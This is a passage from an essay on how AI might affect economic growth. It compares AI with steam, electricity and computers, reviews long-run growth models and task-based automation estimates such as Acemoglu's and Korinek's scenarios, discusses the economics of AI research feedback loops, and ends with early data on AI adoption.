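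Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that the period is not a template for a general-purpose technology seriously harming workers' living standards. The disagreement is partly about cause. Wages can stagnate because machines take workers' jobs, or because a growing population competes for work while productivity rises slowly. Crafts's earlier figures fit the second explanation, since British total factor productivity grew by only 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831 and steam contributed almost none of that growth. New technology may even have kept wages from falling. The hand-loom weavers' losses, however, are not in doubt. Engels' pause is good evidence that a new technology can permanently ruin a particular trade, but weaker evidence that it will hold down wages in general for fifty years.

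### What three cases can show

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and economists picked them because they succeeded. Anyone who studies only technologies that eventually transformed production will find that slow starts always end well. David recalls that the atomic age began with promises of power "too cheap to meter", but nobody now uses nuclear energy as the model for a productivity surge. Adding more cases may not help. David and Wright note that some lists of general purpose technologies include lasers and the factory system, and they worry that the concept is "getting out of hand".

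The lags also depend on when one starts counting. Crafts gives about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and the computer surge came within about 45 years of the first business machines. Other starting points are just as reasonable:

| Technology | Usual starting point | Later starting point | Strongest measured gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | Better boilers, early 1840s | 1850–1870 |
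| Electricity | Central power stations, early 1880s | Unit drive, around 1900 | 1919–1929 |
| Computers | Business computers, 1950s | The microprocessor, around 1970 | 1996–2001 |

Counting from the later dates, the strongest gains began after about 10 years for steam, 20 for electricity and 25 for computers. These lags get longer over time, whereas on the usual count steam's is by far the longest. The choice of starting date also matters for AI, whose gains could seem overdue if counted from the research of the 1950s but not if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

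In 1999, David and Wright thought the history of electricity was a good reason not to be disappointed in computers yet. They denied that it showed a productivity surge must come, or that computers would spread along the same curve. A surge was already under way when they wrote, but it faded within a few years, whereas they credit the 1920s with launching an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

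The most serious limitation is that none of these technologies automated thinking in general. Computers came closest, since they took over arithmetic and record-keeping, but people still decided what to calculate and what to do with the answer. According to Trajtenberg (2017) in *AI as the next GPT*, the prevailing view among economists at a conference he attended was that AI will displace more workers than earlier technologies did, though he adds that gloomy predictions about technology have rarely come true. The three histories support Garfinkel's claim that general purpose technologies bring gradual change, but they provide very little evidence about how quickly AI would spread if it replaced human labour.

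### Would AI spread faster?

British factories had to wait for an electricity grid, but AI runs on networks that already exist, so a firm with an internet connection can start using a model the same day. A mill owner who expected better steam engines also had a reason to delay buying one, whereas a firm that rents AI as an online service can get the next version without replacing any equipment.

Firms may get access to AI faster than they can reorganise work around it. Giving every employee an AI assistant in an unchanged office may be like connecting an electric motor to the old shafts, which was quick and useful but achieved very little compared with redesigning the work. Redesign raises problems that faster software does not solve. A hospital that wants to drop a doctor's check on a diagnosis has to know who is liable for a mistake, and it needs staff who can run the new process. Britain's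 experience with electricity suggests that a shortage of the right skills can shrink the gains even when the technology spreads quickly.

How soon the gains from AI arrive depends largely on whether they have to come from existing organisations. American manufacturers gained most from electricity when they built new plants, because a new plant had no old shafts to work around. New firms that used AI for most of their work from the beginning could similarly avoid converting existing routines. They could grow quickly in software or advertising. A new hospital or bank would still need licences, capital and the trust of its customers, and would probably take years to displace the old ones.

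## What long-run growth data can show

Even at their peak, steam and computers each added less than two percentage points a year to growth. The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions involved much larger changes, which show up only in records covering thousands of years. Economists who have estimated world population and output that far back find that growth has clearly sped up enormously, but they disagree about whether it did so steadily, as the world economy got bigger, or in a few separate jumps.

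### Doubling times since the Stone Age

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into eras of exponential growth, each with a constant doubling time. He fits curves to estimates of world output since two million BCE in two ways. One adds the curves, and needs an extra curve between farming and industry that has no obvious meaning. The other, which Hanson prefers, blends the curves so that one era can replace another sharply or gradually.

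The last column below is a cross-check that uses only the first and last estimates for each period. The foraging figure comes from population estimates published in 1960, and the other two come from the output figures in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

| Era | Doubling time, curves added | Doubling time, curves blended | Doubling time, start and end points only |
|---|---|---|---|
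| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | About 206,000 years (1 million to 25,000 BCE) |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | About 1,300 years (10,000 BCE to 1820) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | About 30 years (1820 to 2019) |

The foraging figures agree more closely than the underlying data justify. Hanson's depend on two early population estimates, and *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) questions both. Geneticists based the estimate for two million BCE on the number of people who left descendants, rather than the number alive. The later estimate, half a million people, appears to contain an arithmetic error, since the area and population density in its source multiply to 9.65 million.

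For population since the beginning of farming, Roodman adopts margins of error of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE and 25% for 1700. Errors this large need not change an average over a whole era much. If output in 10,000 BCE was half or double the usual estimate, the farming figure in the last column only moves to about 1,200 or 1,500 years. But whether growth sped up *during* the farming era depends on the estimates for dates within the era, and a moderate error in those can change the answer.

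The shortest industrial doubling time, 6.3 years, is doubtful for another reason. Hanson's blended version treats the world as halfway through a slow transition in 2020, so growth should still have been accelerating. Instead, the world economy's doubling time lengthened from about 15 years when Hanson was writing to 19 years for the doubling that ended in 2019.

Growth became more than a hundred times faster with farming and at least 40 times faster again with industry. No plausible correction to the data would make these changes small.

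### Growth that rises with size

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that growth had accelerated throughout history because larger populations produced more ideas. Roodman writes this kind of relationship as:

g = s × y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy or population, and s is a constant. B measures how strongly growth responds to size. Suppose an economy starts out growing at 0.1% a year, which is roughly the pace of the farming era:

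| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes | 693 years | 576 years | 500 years |
| Second doubling takes | 693 years | 394 years | 250 years |
| Tenth doubling takes | 693 years | 19 years | 1 year |
| Growth rate once the economy is 1,000 times larger | 0.1% | 4.5% | 100% |
| Economy becomes infinite after | Never | 1,818 years | 1,000 years |

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. When B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so endless doublings fit into a limited period, just as 500 + 250 + 125 and so on never exceeds 1,000. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke, but the curve fitted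 past population well.

Kremer estimated B at 1.22, using population figures up to 1960. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, also found that growth rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, which implies a B of about 1. AI Impacts used output estimates by the economist Brad De Long, who calculated early incomes partly from population growth, so his series is not an independent check on the population data.

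Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects all later centuries. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and other data selections give values from 0.43 to 0.63. The model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. Davidson (2021) calls growth above that rate explosive in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*.

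Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could surge or collapse, not as a literal forecast. He also tested how well the model would have predicted each period from the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was in the top tenth of the model's predictions, so the 19th century looks like a break even from an accelerating trend. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

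That recent shortfall delays the date considerably. Leaving out the random shocks, the time remaining before infinity is 1 ÷ (B × g). A date of 2047 would require the world economy to have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Its average growth since 2000 was about 3.7%, which moves the date to around 2069, even if growth starts accelerating again at once.

### Growth that comes in jumps

Hanson reads long-run growth as episodic, with only a few fundamental changes in history. In each, a new way of producing begins as a small part of the economy, keeps growing at its own faster rate, and eventually becomes most of the economy. Farming populations, for example, had been growing for several thousand years before farming dominated world output. Hanson suggests that a new way of producing may not be possible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

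If the next jump resembled earlier ones, the economy would end up doubling every one to three weeks in Hanson's preferred version. In the version that adds the curves, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. Two ways of joining the same curves thus give results that differ by a factor of almost 100, which is unsurprising with so few jumps to learn from. The preferred version also implied that the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as one of the previous two, depending on which era is used. Hanson's model describes the past reasonably well, but its forecasts deserve little weight.

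### Garfinkel's test and the replies

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) tests the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the 20th century, which would mean B = 1 in the equation. The paper estimates B from population figures starting in 10,000 BCE and re-estimates it as later data are added. B was significantly below 1, and it was not significantly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

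The result depends partly on how he weighted the data. When he gave more weight to estimates covering longer periods, B was above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of a single observation for 10,000 to 5,000 BCE, when farming was beginning. Without that observation, the acceleration was again undetectable until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

Including data from the modern era doesn't help distinguish the two readings. If growth had been zero until 1700 and 2% a year ever since, the same method would still give a B above zero. So a curve that fits all of history well may be fitting one large jump in the growth rate.

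Garfinkel's main conclusion was that nobody knows much about growth before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological studies that estimate changes in a region's population by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones. Most showed a sharp rise, often followed by a flat or falling population. This pattern looks more like jumps than steady acceleration, but Garfinkel read it off published graphs without running his own statistics. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that the studies were no use for this purpose.

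In the comments under the post, Roodman replied that the important question is whether B exceeds zero, not whether it equals 1. As the table above shows, growth with a B of 0.55 still accelerates without limit. Garfinkel agreed, and accepted that his document was confusing because it switched between the two questions. But this doesn't strengthen the evidence for early acceleration, because his estimates from before 1700 were also consistent with a B of zero.

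Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that the estimates for 1 to 1500 CE were probably too noisy to use, and he used population growth to show why. If the population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for 1 CE is too low and the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is much more plausible, and the evidence of acceleration largely disappears.

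Christiano did not think this favoured jumps, because a model with three separate eras has more adjustable numbers than the hyperbolic model and so should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that growth accelerated continuously after 1500, when the data are best, and that three constant growth rates fit that period badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries could produce the same pattern. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas had given the Old World's population an unusual boost at that time.

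Garfinkel leans towards jumps mostly because of how historians describe the Industrial Revolution. It began in Britain, while China, with about 30 times the population, made negligible technological progress. Before coal, economies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, which put a soft ceiling on growth. Christiano regarded the difference between Britain and China as noise, because a few centuries is a short time on the scale of the model.

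The comparison with China is more persuasive than the regressions because it doesn't depend on guesses about ancient populations. However, it is evidence against population size as the main cause of growth, not against every kind of gradual acceleration. Garfinkel concluded only that jumps were at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbolic trend.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The population account attributes the slowdown after about 1960 to falling birth rates. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and for most of history more food meant more people. Then families in richer societies began to have fewer children. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Extra output still paid for research, but it no longer produced extra people to do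 it. Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* is named after this change.

Davidson argues that the same account explains why income per person has grown so steadily in the leading economies for 150 years. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, an exponentially growing population can keep the growth rate constant but can't raise it. Growth accelerates only if higher output also increases the population.

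The American data fit this less well. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but income per person kept growing at about the same rate. A rising share of people working in research could have offset the slowdown in population growth, though that share cannot rise forever.

AI that could do research might restore the feedback without any change in birth rates. Firms could spend their extra output on chips and power stations, use them to run more AI researchers, and turn the resulting ideas into more output. In Roodman's illustration of why such a loop accelerates, doubling every worker, machine and skill doubles output, and doubling technology too quadruples it. That leaves four times as much to invest in the next round.

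This argument applies only if AI replaces researchers. An AI assistant that made every scientist twice as productive would greatly increase growth, but the number of scientists would still depend on the number of people. Even an AI researcher might have to wait for slow experiments or human approval, and these bottlenecks could stop the loop from accelerating. Population history cannot show how serious the bottlenecks would be, so economists have to rely on formal models of growth.

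### Another acceleration

Growth rates have changed enormously before, so the steadiness of the past two centuries, a short part of the record, is a weak reason to dismiss explosive growth. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, thinks another acceleration is plausible whether or not past growth came in jumps, though the case is somewhat weaker if it did. Garfinkel wrote that if growth did come in jumps, the two past jumps could imply a better-than-even chance of at least one more, depending on one's starting assumptions. That estimate isn't tied to a particular period or to AI as the cause.

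The same history is compatible with a slowdown. Andrey Korotayev, who also finds a hyperbolic pattern in the past, argues that the date when the curve becomes infinite more likely marks the point where progress begins to slow. We can't settle this from the population figures, because what happens next depends on whether AI can do the work.

History is slightly more informative about how long a transition might take. Around 1750 the world economy took about a century to double, so Britain's hundred-year Industrial Revolution lasted roughly one doubling. A doubling now takes about 20 years. If the length of a transition depends on doublings rather than years, a comparable change today could take a couple of decades. This extrapolates from one case, but it weakens the argument that a deep transformation must be slow because earlier ones took generations.

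Such a change could also be well under way before it affected total output much. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. If it began at 0.1% of output and doubled every year, it would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to growth in its first year. Seven years later it would be nearly a tenth of the economy and would add more than nine points the next year. Most fast-growing industries slow down long before that, as Hanson notes. But if one did not, a government that waited for national growth to rise before acting would have very little time left.

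## What growth models predict when AI does human work

Whether an automated part of the economy could keep doubling depends on how much it would still need from people. Economists study this with models that divide production into tasks, some of which machines take over. Depending on the assumptions, the models' predictions range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to growth of 15% a year.

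### Production as a set of tasks

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a type of work, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Either a worker or a machine can do it, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Automation moves the task from labour to capital. AI can also leave the task with the worker and help them do it faster.

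If automation and assistance cut the cost of a task by the same amount, they raise total productivity equally, but they affect wages very differently. Suppose a firm pays people $100 to review some contracts, then finds software that does it for $95. The economy saves $5, but workers lose $100 in wages until they find other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they displace people without adding much to output.

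The effect on the whole economy also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is above 1, plenty of one task can largely make up for a shortage of another, but when it is below 1, the scarce task limits total output, as when a hospital has unlimited diagnoses but too few nurses to treat its patients. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5. This value traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates are above 1.

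### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known small estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which reduces the whole problem to one multiplication:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

He started from the roughly 20% of tasks that AI could in principle affect, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with language models suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour accounted for 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the overall saving was 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71%.

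That was the upper limit in the April 2024 draft, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) used a saving of 14.4% instead, which gives 0.66%. Acemoglu considers even these figures too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear right answer. In June 2026 he gave a figure of about 0.55% over a decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He expected GDP to rise more than productivity, by 1 to 1.5%, because firms that adopt AI also add capital.

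The highest of these estimates is only 0.07 percentage points a year. American total factor productivity grew by 0.8% in 2025, so an effect this small would be hard to see in the statistics.

The estimate covers existing tasks that become cheaper but leaves out most of what AI might do for research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* treats this omission as the estimate's biggest flaw and argues that even a mild change, such as more scientific fields using computing-heavy methods, could double productivity growth. The doubling is conjecture, but leaving out most of AI's effect on research still makes the estimate a poor guide to AI's total effect.

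Acemoglu's calculation also gives little weight to new tasks, though he regards them as the most promising way for AI to help workers. He points out that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, could do harm, so including new tasks would not necessarily raise the estimate of AI's social value.

The inputs are also dated. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with language models that are now several generations old. Someone who thinks AI can already do much more could put larger numbers into the same formula without disputing Acemoglu's economics.

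### Bottleneck tasks

Even if AI became unlimited at some tasks, the remaining ones could restrict the gains. Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks and completes one unit of each. With an elasticity of 1/2, total output is:

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/y across all tasks)

Here y is the amount of a task that the economy completes. If AI automates half of the tasks without limit, 1/y falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the others:

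Y = 1 ÷ (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 2

So output only doubles, no matter how good AI becomes at its half.

This result assumes that the displaced workers do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the economy also does twice as much of that work, and output quadruples. The table shows how much output grows as AI takes over a larger share of tasks.

| Share of tasks automated without limit | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
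|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

An AI that did 90% of all tasks would produce an enormous but one-time increase in the size of the economy. The last few tasks matter most, since going from automating 90% of tasks to 99% has a much bigger effect than going from zero to 50%.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters just as much. If AI multiplied the output of its half of the tasks by ten and the displaced workers stayed idle, total output would rise to 1.8 times its original level with an elasticity of 1/2, but to 3.2 times with an elasticity of 1. An elasticity of 1 also means total output has no ceiling, because enough output from the automated tasks can always make up for the rest.

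In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones connect bottlenecks to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards whatever is hard to make more productive. In the example where the output of the automated tasks grows tenfold and the elasticity is 1/2, these tasks' share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, so further improvements to them add very little.

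Their work also shows how continual automation can produce ordinary, steady growth. In the middle column of the table, output doubles whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. If AI took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy would grow at a constant rate. This may be why two centuries of mechanisation have not led to explosive growth.

Ian Goldin, an Oxford economist, makes a similar argument about sectors in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*. He expects AI to have little effect on productivity in care, construction, hospitality and personal services. It could boost manufacturing and professions such as law and banking, but these make up about 20% of the American and British economies. Doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%.

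If tasks are complements, Goldin's arithmetic overstates the gain. With an elasticity of 1/2, doubling productivity in a fifth of the economy raises output by about 13%, even when workers can move freely. But a 20% gain over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year, nearly doubling American growth. His conclusion depends mostly on which sectors he chooses. Korinek and colleagues count management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive work that AI could reach, and 62% of American workers hold such jobs, including many in hospitals, hotels and building firms.

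### When machines can do every task

If machines can do everything, labour drops out of the production function:

Y = A × K

A is now the amount of output that a dollar's worth of capital produces in a year. People save a fraction s of output and turn it into new machines, while a fraction δ of the existing machines wears out. Capital and output then both grow at the rate:

g = s × A − δ

With a saving rate of 25% and 5% of capital wearing out each year, growth depends on how productive the machines are:

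| Yearly output per dollar of capital (A) | Growth rate | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | 2% | About 33 years |
| $0.40 | 5% | 14 years |
| $0.80 | 15% | 5 years |
| $1.40 | 30% | Under 3 years |

Growth does not fade in this model, because each new machine supplies its own labour.

The top row is roughly the ratio of output to capital that Korinek and colleagues use for the United States today. At that ratio, even complete automation would leave growth near its current rate. (Today's output also depends on workers, so machines alone might at first produce less.) Fast growth requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce. A machine that produces $0.80 a year for each dollar it cost makes back its cost in output in 15 months. For explosive growth of 30% a year, it would have to do so in under nine months.

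Besides machines, an economy needs land, energy and minerals, which are limited. Suppose these fixed resources have a weight of 5% in production and the economy starts out growing at 15%. By the time capital has grown a thousandfold, its growth rate has fallen to about 9%. The boom would slow but still be enormous. If other inputs are poor substitutes for these resources, the limits could constrain growth much sooner.

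People could still work in this economy, but nobody would pay them more than the cost of a machine that did the same job. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models wages during the transition to it. In the paper, wages depend on a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and the accumulation of capital, which makes workers more productive at the remaining tasks. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they can start to fall before then if automation outpaces investment by too much.

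### The case for and against explosive growth

Full automation alone produces fast but constant growth. Growth keeps accelerating only if A also rises, which could happen if machines also did research and so restored the feedback that once ran through population growth. Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on this combination.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu emphasise that firms could expand an AI workforce as fast as they could build chips, whereas a human workforce takes decades to grow. They consider nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence in it is not justified.

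The saving rate would probably not stay at 25% either. In GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI (Erdil et al., 2025), spending on computing increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which raises output, which then pays for more computing. Investors who foresee this have a reason to spend heavily before most of the gains arrive. High investment could therefore be an early sign of fast growth, but it could equally mean that investors are too optimistic.

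Acemoglu's position is closer to these authors' than his estimate suggests. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and he doubts that such AI is close. He and Davidson therefore disagree largely about what AI will be able to do, and only partly about what would happen to the economy if it could do everything.

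### The research feedback loop

AI can speed up its own development before it automates the whole economy. Better algorithms make models more capable, which can help researchers find better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this loop would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs.

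Automating AI research is not enough. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, automated researchers could still slow down. The strength of the loop is the product of three links, and the acceleration sustains itself if that product is above 1:

1. **Research to algorithms.** Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. Both have recently been tripling each year.
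2. **Algorithms to capability.** Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests.
3. **Capability to research.** The authors have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort an extra point adds, so they calculate how much it would have to add.

At a rate of about 15%, each round of improvement is as large as the last, because 0.065 points adds 1% to research effort, which makes algorithms another 1% more efficient.

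They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, well short of the 15% threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower still.

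Even if the loop stays below the threshold, AI could more than double the effect of each human discovery without setting off self-sustaining acceleration. At 9% a point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of a little under 0.6%, then a smaller one, and so on. Including the original 1%, these improvements add up to more than 2%.

The comparison is also sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they cite another estimate that it grows tenfold. If research effort still tripled, tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. Growth of 2.5-fold would raise the threshold to about 18%. In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out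 a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's best-supported finding is that the loop is getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

Several bottlenecks could stop it. One is the supply of chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Another is that AI may be good at only some kinds of research. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power one of them needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, just as in the economy with half its tasks automated.

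AI agents are likely to do best where they can test ideas cheaply. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give the example of finding better ways to prompt a model. Agents can try many prompts quickly, but testing whether a change to a model's initial training works at full scale takes a long and expensive run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect temporary "growth spurts". They think AI could improve rapidly at mathematics, coding and its own optimisation without improving as much at the work that makes up most of the economy, in which case AI research would accelerate long before GDP did.

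Other feedback loops could make up some of the shortfall. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Several loops can be self-sustaining together even if none of them is alone. These loops are slower because firms have to build data centres, which other people can obstruct. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

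### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. They set out three scenarios for the United States up to the start of 2030, without saying how likely each is. The scenarios' growth rates are for the final year only.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
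| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total factor productivity compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
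| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the economy in the model grows by 2% a year and unemployment is 3.8%.

The modest scenario's productivity gain of 0.7% is almost the same as Acemoglu's, though it arrives sooner. Most of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios comes from the first three rows. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it three times as often, and the gain from each use is about 2.7 times as large (measured in logarithms, as in the paper). Multiplied together, these make the effect about 20 times as large. Acemoglu's multiplication with the extreme inputs gives a productivity gain of about 14%, close to the full model's 13.4%. An extreme forecast for 2030 therefore requires AI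 to improve and spread very quickly, but it doesn't require any unusual economic theory.

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% during a wave of automation that covers only cognitive work. Growth would eventually slow as AI ran out of new tasks to take over, because people would still do the physical ones. A fully automated economy with an A of 0.8 would also grow at about 15%, but it would keep doing so as long as it had enough land, energy and materials. The 15.4% rate is only about half the rate that Davidson counts as explosive.

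The research feedback loop contributes very little. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by 0.6% by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take decades to accumulate. The authors say this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, describes the extreme scenario as likely to be driven by AI systems that improve themselves. The model takes AI's capabilities as given, so the two accounts are compatible only if self-improvement explains how AI becomes so capable.

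Wages depend heavily on how easily firms can add capital, which the authors admit nobody has measured. In the extreme scenario, average wages rise by 9.7% under their preferred assumption. They rise by 30% if capital is available without limit at the usual return, but fall by 9% if it is scarce. These differences reflect the race between automation and investment that Korinek and Suh describe.

### What people would buy

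Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, objects in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that the scenarios look only at supply. She argues that few economists ask what higher productivity would be for. Growth comes from meeting people's needs, and once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, people look for something else to spend money on. In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of the British economy and printing 0.5%, though the economy could not do without either.

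The models already include part of this objection. When tasks are complements, people spend a falling share of their income on the ones that become cheap, so AI's share of the economy could shrink, as electricity's did. By Acemoglu's formula, halving the cost of something that makes up 2% of the economy raises output by only about 1%. But a technology with a small share today may still have contributed a lot while it was getting cheaper, which is the period the scenarios cover.

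Coyle's point is a stronger objection to forecasts of permanent growth. She expects people to put more value on trust, relationships and handmade things as machine-made goods become abundant. If customers want their teacher or nurse to be human, those jobs remain bottlenecks even when a machine could do them. The third case, in which machines do every task, would then never fully happen.

Demand could also fall if AI puts many people out of work, because they would spend less and the businesses that sell to them might then cut jobs too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral. The omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The growth figure for that scenario may therefore be too high even if the paper's assumptions about AI are right.

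### Telling the cases apart

Economists can look for signs of which case the economy is heading towards. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) developed tests for a "singularity", a point after which computing makes growth accelerate sharply. If machines were becoming good substitutes for everything else, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

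His data predate modern chatbots, but the reasoning still applies. Total factor productivity growth in 2025 showed no sign of acceleration. A rising capital share would be harder to interpret, because it could signal either complete automation or a large but temporary wave of automation. In the extreme scenario, the share rises from 40% to 55% by 2030 even though people still do all the physical work.

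These models support Garfinkel's claim that replacing human labour would bring an unusually deep change, since output behaves very differently once no task depends on people. They provide much less support for the idea that the change would be fast. Korinek and colleagues choose how widely people will use AI in 2030 before they run the model, and the formula for full automation applies only once machines can do everything.

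No one could have identified the right scenario from the state of the economy in mid-2026 either, because all three start from the same figures, with AI affecting 14% of tasks and people using it for a tenth of the work within them. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. It will appear late in the GDP figures, but should appear earlier in the extent of AI's use and how much it saves each time.

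## What measurements of AI in use show so far

Economists can now study AI's effects directly instead of inferring them from models or older technologies. They can count the firms that use it, follow individual programmers from month to month, and look for missing jobs in payroll records. Most of this evidence is American, and the most detailed comes from software, where AI has spread furthest.

### How widely firms and workers use AI

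The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 firms and publishes new results every two weeks. Until autumn 2025 it asked whether a firm had recently used AI "in producing goods or services". *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 9% had in mid-2025. In November the Bureau switched to asking about "any of its business functions", which also covers support work such as marketing. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% by the end of the year.

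Most of that doubling probably came from the question's new wording. Under the old wording, adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, and at that pace it would have risen from 9% to only about 12% in half a year.

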